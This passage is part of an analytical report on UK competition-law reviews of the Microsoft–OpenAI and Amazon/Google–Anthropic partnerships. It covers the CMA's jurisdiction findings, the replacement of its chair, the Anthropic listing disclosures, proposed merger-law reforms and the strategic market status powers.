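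### Influence without control

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI chose its own models and research, found new investors, negotiated away some of Microsoft's exclusive right to supply its compute, and did business with Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft had a lot of power, but it was mainly the power to obstruct OpenAI's plans, some of which it could make slow, expensive or impossible.

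*Open and shut?*, a commentary by the London law firm Macfarlanes, concluded from this that companies that can point to real decisions made against an investor's interests will have an important part of the evidence they need to show that the investor is not in control.

The CMA's conclusion is reasonable on the evidence from early 2025, but its reasoning is less satisfying. It had found that OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft for compute, and it had seen many signs of Microsoft using its position. At this stage the CMA had to rule out even the possibility of control on that evidence, which is a stronger claim than saying control was unlikely. It wrote little about this difference in its published reasoning.

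The CMA also asked whether Microsoft "currently" had control. From November 2023 until late 2024 OpenAI still had its old funding arrangements, and its compute exclusivity formally lasted until January 2025. Microsoft might have gained control in that period and then lost it. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft did not control OpenAI at the time of the decision and that "therefore" no change of control had taken place, which does not follow. This approach is defensible in practice, because the CMA has little reason to unwind control that has already ended, but the CMA never said whether the suspicion that started the inquiry had been right at the time.

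Macfarlanes raised the possibility that Microsoft and OpenAI had changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry. If they did, the inquiry may have reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without a ruling. It would also mean that companies can escape a UK merger review by renegotiating while it is under way, without making a binding promise to the CMA to keep the new terms. The CMA is protected against this because its decision covers the partnership only "in its current form". The CMA noted that nobody yet knew what stake or rights Microsoft would have after OpenAI's restructuring, which OpenAI (2025) announced that October.

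### The competition concerns it never assessed

Because the case ended on jurisdiction, the CMA never tested the harms that had worried it:

- Microsoft might restrict access to OpenAI's models for competitors in cloud services, office software and other markets where it was already strong.
- OpenAI might become such an important customer for specialised AI computing that its ties to Microsoft would hurt other suppliers.
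- Microsoft and OpenAI might compete less with each other in developing models, distributing them and offering products such as chatbots.

Weil, the law firm that also criticised the handling of Google's case, found it hard to see how anyone could substantiate these concerns when so many developers were competing. That is a fair answer to part of the first concern, since a cloud company that cannot offer GPT loses less if Claude or Gemini is just as good. The CMA's own research on cloud services found that surveyed customers rated OpenAI's models the best available, but that the choice of models was not yet a strong reason for picking one cloud company over another. Weil's argument is weaker on the loss of competition between Microsoft and OpenAI. The civil-society groups had asked whether Microsoft was slowing or abandoning its own AI work because it could use OpenAI's, and the CMA did not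 publish an answer.

### Fifteen months and a new chair

Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, conceded on LinkedIn that the 15 months of work leading up to the one-day formal inquiry had been "an exceptionally extended period of review", Thurrott reported. He attributed the length to the review's complexity, the changing terms and a wish on both sides to keep talking as they changed.

On 21 January 2025, the day Microsoft announced the new compute terms, the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The business secretary said he wanted regulators "supercharging the economy with pro-business decisions" (Department for Business and Trade, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA*, 2025). Officially, Bokkerink had resigned. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said he had a "different strategic approach" from the government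 (Alliance News, *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor*, 2025). Retail Week reported that ministers had ousted him, and quoted his warning that competition authorities could become "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests".

Rosa Curling, co-director of Foxglove, told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then, within weeks of Gurr's arrival, decided that "everything was absolutely fine all along". She accused the technology companies of persuading the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reports that the CMA responded by pointing to Bamford's post. He had written that nobody should take the finding as a "clean bill of health" on competition, and that the CMA had to keep within the limits set by Parliament.

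Curling was wrong that the CMA had found everything to be fine. Gurr's past at Amazon also weakens the accusation, because Amazon is Microsoft's biggest competitor in cloud services and had little to gain from the CMA dropping this case, except perhaps a more lenient regulator in general. The more serious charge is that the CMA intervened less because the government wanted it to.

Most lawyers who commented on the case thought the decision could be justified on its legal merits. Macfarlanes wrote that the facts appeared to support it, but suggested that the CMA might be relieved not to spend "political capital" on a contentious review. Alex Haffner of the law firm Fladgate called the decision "relatively straightforward" in Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe*, but expected it to add to suspicions that the government was pressuring the CMA. Weil instead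 complained that the CMA had investigated the companies for 15 months only to find that it had no jurisdiction.

The dates give the CMA some support. Its account of the new compute terms cites answers that Microsoft and OpenAI gave in October 2024, so it probably knew three months before Gurr arrived that changes were coming. Microsoft told the CMA on 13 January 2025 that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice". Bokkerink was still chair then, and under him the CMA had already found that the Mistral, Amazon and Google partnerships did not qualify.

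But no legal deadline applied during the preliminary work, so the CMA could choose when to finish. It also had to weigh the evidence as a whole, without a bright-line test. It is hard to check how close the case was, because many of the most important passages are blacked out at the companies' request. No published document shows when the CMA's staff reached their view, or whether the government's wishes came up when they did. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* reports that MPs later questioned whether the CMA could act independently of ministers, when they examined Gurr's permanent appointment in early 2026.

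## The partnerships, the law and the CMA's other powers since the decisions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the same three partnerships without having to decide whether any was a merger. In January 2024 it ordered the companies to hand over information, using a power that lets it study an industry without bringing a case. The FTC (2025) announced its staff's report on 17 January 2025, seven weeks before the CMA dropped the Microsoft case.

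The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, some rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. This requirement makes the investment partly a way of selling cloud computing. The developer gets chips it would have had to rent anyway, but has less money to spend with a rival supplier. The staff worried that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

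The European Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis, according to Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner. EU merger law requires "decisive influence", which is closer to de facto control than to material influence. The Commission therefore did not need to ask whether Microsoft had some lesser power, and its conclusion is consistent with the CMA's. The Commission continued to ask about the exclusivity terms under the EU's rules on anticompetitive agreements.

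### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI and Microsoft announced the terms of OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI's non-profit parent, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% and the power to appoint the company's directors.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing capacity, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032. In April 2026 the companies loosened the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud company.

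The CMA had already found that Microsoft had material influence, so the 27% stake, which would normally be good evidence of such influence, could not count as a new event on that basis. It would matter only if it helped raise Microsoft's influence to de facto control. Most of the other changes are evidence against such control, with the Azure commitment the main exception.

This exposes a gap in the UK rules, because Microsoft could in principle gain much more power at OpenAI than it had in 2019 without giving the CMA a new chance to review the deal.

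### What Anthropic disclosed when it went public

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made public many of the terms that the CMA had withheld. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) set out the financing terms from the first version of the filing.

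| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Ordinary voting rights | None | None |
| Ownership cap, which the investor can waive | 12% | 14.99% |
| Further financing agreed in 2026 | Up to $15 billion | Up to $20 billion, less up to $10 billion if Google bought shares at the listing |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110 billion, to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |

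A cap limits how many of Amazon's convertible notes can become shares. Amazon is above that cap, so the remaining notes stay as interest-free debt. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing.

Voting rights are unlikely to give Amazon or Google influence over Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed that a single share held by its seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Amazon's and Google's shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

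The financing gives Amazon and Google more leverage over Anthropic. Amazon's money becomes available in $5 billion portions as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Google's depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic has beaten those targets in the past, so they give Google little leverage while business is good, but they would give it more in a bad year, when Anthropic would need the money most.

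The minimum spending terms also weaken an argument that helped Google in 2024, that Anthropic could respond to any pressure by moving its work to Amazon. Anthropic must now pay the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, subject to some adjustments, so moving work to Amazon wouldn't release it from paying Google. It can leave the contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

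On the other hand, Anthropic has more suppliers than it had in 2024. It has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and it rents capacity from SpaceXAI under contracts worth up to $120.5 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, quotes Anthropic as saying it manages its various chips "as a single, fungible pool". If that is roughly true, moving work between suppliers is technically easier than the civil-society groups feared. Google has also invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, by Lichtenberg's figures, which gives it a good reason to keep supplying Anthropic with chips.

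Anthropic has also come to rely more on the cloud companies for sales. Their marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share was 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms, and that the companies might put their own need for computing capacity ahead of Anthropic's.

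Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that any of these risks have materialised. But they contrast sharply with Anthropic's statements in 2024 that its partnerships did not diminish its independence. Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

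A finding that Google has no material influence would probably still stand on these facts, though the case for it is weaker than before. Amazon's position is harder to judge, as it was in 2024, and important details remain secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the redacted passages in the published contracts include the targets for Google's money and the capacity milestones for Amazon's.

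### Would Anthropic pass the turnover test now?

The Amazon case ended in 2024 because Anthropic was too small in the UK. Its UK sales in 2026 are very unlikely to be that small.

For a deal completed now, the target needs UK turnover above £100 million, or about $130 million at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to $33.3 billion. Anthropic would exceed the threshold if UK customers accounted for 0.4% of that total. At 2%, its UK revenue would be about $670 million, or more than £500 million.

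Anthropic's true UK share is not public, but 0.4% would be remarkably low, given that its British subscriptions had reportedly overtaken OpenAI's by August (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests*). But the CMA normally uses the last completed financial year, as it did with Amazon. For a review opened in December 2026, that would be 2025, when Anthropic sold much less, so the result is less certain.

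Passing the test would not reopen either case, because growth in a company's sales is not a merger. The CMA would still need an event within the four-month limit that brought Anthropic and its investor under common control.

For Google, such an event would mean gaining material influence over Anthropic for the first time. Because the CMA found in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence, the CMA would have to show that something new, such as the 2026 financing or spending terms, had raised Google's influence to that level.

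Amazon's case is less clear because the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. If Amazon already had it in 2024, the time limit for reviewing that event has probably passed, and the CMA could act only if Amazon moved up to de facto control, as with Microsoft. If Amazon did not have it in 2024, it may have gained it through the agreement it signed with Anthropic in April 2026. The CMA can therefore argue for the later date, and Amazon, which has always denied having material influence, would find it awkward to reply that it had it all along.

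The CMA would also have to act quickly, by a deadline that depends on when the material facts became public. Fortune (2026) had already reported on Amazon's additional investment by June. If that publicity was enough, the deadline has passed. If the material facts emerged only with Anthropic's filing on 26 October, the CMA would have until late February 2027.

### Closed lists for open-ended tests

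The law governing any such case may soon change. The CMA updated its merger guidance in October 2025, and in January 2026 the government proposed to go further by limiting what the CMA may consider. Both were responses to complaints from businesses that nobody could tell which deals the CMA would review. JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda* called the tests for material influence and share of supply "notoriously expansive".

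The new guidance added to the list of factors that may indicate material influence. For the share of supply test, the CMA indicated that it would generally keep to the measures named in the Act, such as value and quantity. However, guidance can change, and it does not alter the CMA's legal powers. The government wants to put closed lists in the statute.

The proposed list for material influence has five entries, which Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* sets out in full. The terms the CMA examined in the three partnerships fit easily into that list.

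| Proposed factor | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic | Microsoft–OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholdings or votes, for example 15% or more, alone or combined with other factors | Notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares and convertible notes | Largest investor, with a share of profits |
| Board seats or rights to appoint directors | None | None | A right to appoint, never used and removed in 2023 |
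| Strategic vetoes or voting rights | None published | None found | Some licence terms involving consent |
| Access to confidential strategic information | Possibly, through consultation rights | Possibly, through consultation rights | Possibly, through regular contact with managers |
| Commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements | Compute, distribution and joint chip work | Compute and distribution | Compute, funding and licences |

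Macfarlanes concluded that the CMA "would still have had grounds" to carry out its AI inquiries. That seems right. The last entry would be enough on its own, because nearly every source of influence in these cases was a commercial or financial arrangement, which is what the dependency test from the Mistral case covers. The fourth entry might widen the test. Macfarlanes called it a novel concept and pointed out that many purely passive investors want to see strategic information. If Amazon's ability to see Anthropic's prices on Bedrock counted, the CMA would have an argument that it lacked in 2024.

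The Microsoft case would have ended in the same place. It turned on de facto control, and the proposed list deals with material influence.

For share of supply, the closed list would contain only the measures the Act already names. The CMA would still choose which goods or services to measure. The closed list would have made no difference in the Amazon case, because the CMA could not find a basis for a 25% share even with the open-ended wording. The Inflection case might have been harder for the CMA, because it would have had to argue that a visit to a chatbot website is a "quantity" of the service. That argument might well have succeeded, because most people used chatbots without paying, so sales figures would have missed them.

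Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* treats the proposals as narrowing the CMA's tests, which they do on paper. But the proposed list includes all commercial arrangements, so it excludes very little, and a company planning an AI partnership would learn almost nothing from it about whether the CMA would investigate.

The government's plan to change who decides cases could matter more. It would replace the independent groups that now decide in-depth merger reviews with the CMA's board or its committees, and senior staff would take part. More of the CMA's guidance would also need ministers' approval. The government says it wants to make the CMA's leaders answerable for its biggest decisions. Macfarlanes warned that the change could expose those decisions to political pressure and lobbying, a real concern after ministers replaced the CMA's chair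 in January 2025. The change would not have affected the three partnerships, because none of them reached an in-depth review, but it would affect any future AI deal that did.

The reform is moving slowly. On 13 May 2026, the government included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation. The bill appears in the background notes, *King’s Speech 2026* (2026). Menon (2026) reported in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill* that it would give the CMA's board a role in merger decisions. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote that it would also make clearer whether a merger was likely to face review. But another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, pointed out that the government had not yet published its response to the consultation.

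At the end of October officials were still analysing the responses to the UK government's *Refining our competition regime*, according to its web page. By then the Starmer government, which had proposed the changes, had left office. The CMA keeps its open-ended tests until Parliament passes a bill.

### Powers that do not need a merger

The CMA can also act against a powerful company without showing that it has merged with anyone. In July 2025 an independent CMA group finished an investigation of the UK cloud market. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power, and that few customers switched supplier, partly because of technical barriers and charges for moving data out of a cloud. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete for cloud customers.

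The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", a designation under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 for a firm with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA can set rules for how a designated firm behaves in that activity.

The CMA took a milder course on cloud services. In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft promised to change their data charges and how well their services work with others, and the CMA used its formal powers on Microsoft's business software instead. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft for its "business software ecosystem". The Competition and Markets Authority's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. On 2 December the CMA published the responses to its consultation.

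This investigation addresses one of the worries about Microsoft and OpenAI more directly than the merger case did. The CMA had feared that Microsoft might use the partnership to strengthen its hold on markets such as office software, where it sells Copilot, an AI assistant built largely on OpenAI's models. For example, Microsoft could make it difficult for a British company to use a rival assistant in Word and Excel by giving Copilot better access to the company's documents, or by selling Copilot and Office together at a price that no rival could match. If the CMA designates Microsoft, it can write rules that bar Microsoft from favouring its own products, tying them together or restricting how well competitors' products work with them, without having to decide who controls OpenAI.

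Such rules would not cover most dealings between Microsoft and OpenAI, because they would have to concern the designated activity. The price OpenAI pays for Azure or the terms on which it raises money would normally fall outside them. The CMA can also make wider orders against a designated firm, in principle including an order to sell assets, but only after another investigation has found harm to competition linked to the designated activity. It would be difficult to use this power against Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

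The CMA would find it harder to use its strategic market status powers on the Anthropic partnerships. Amazon does not have that status. Google has had it since October 2025, but for search and mobile platforms, which have little to do with renting chips to Anthropic or selling Claude. The CMA would have to use the Competition Act 1998 against those agreements, as the civil-society groups asked it to in 2024. It would need to prove that particular terms restricted competition or that a dominant company had abused its position, which usually takes years.

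Designation does affect investments directly, because a designated firm must report certain deals worth £25 million or more to the CMA before completing them. The duty applies when a deal raises the firm's holding of shares or votes in a business with UK links to 15% or more, or above 25% or 50%, even if the deal is outside the designated activity. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, and its stake is capped at 14.99%, just below the first threshold. The cap was probably not designed to avoid the reporting duty, since US court filings had revealed a 15% limit before the CMA designated Google. If Google waived the cap and bought more, it might have to tell the CMA in advance, but the CMA would still have to show that Google had gained material influence before it could review the deal as a merger.
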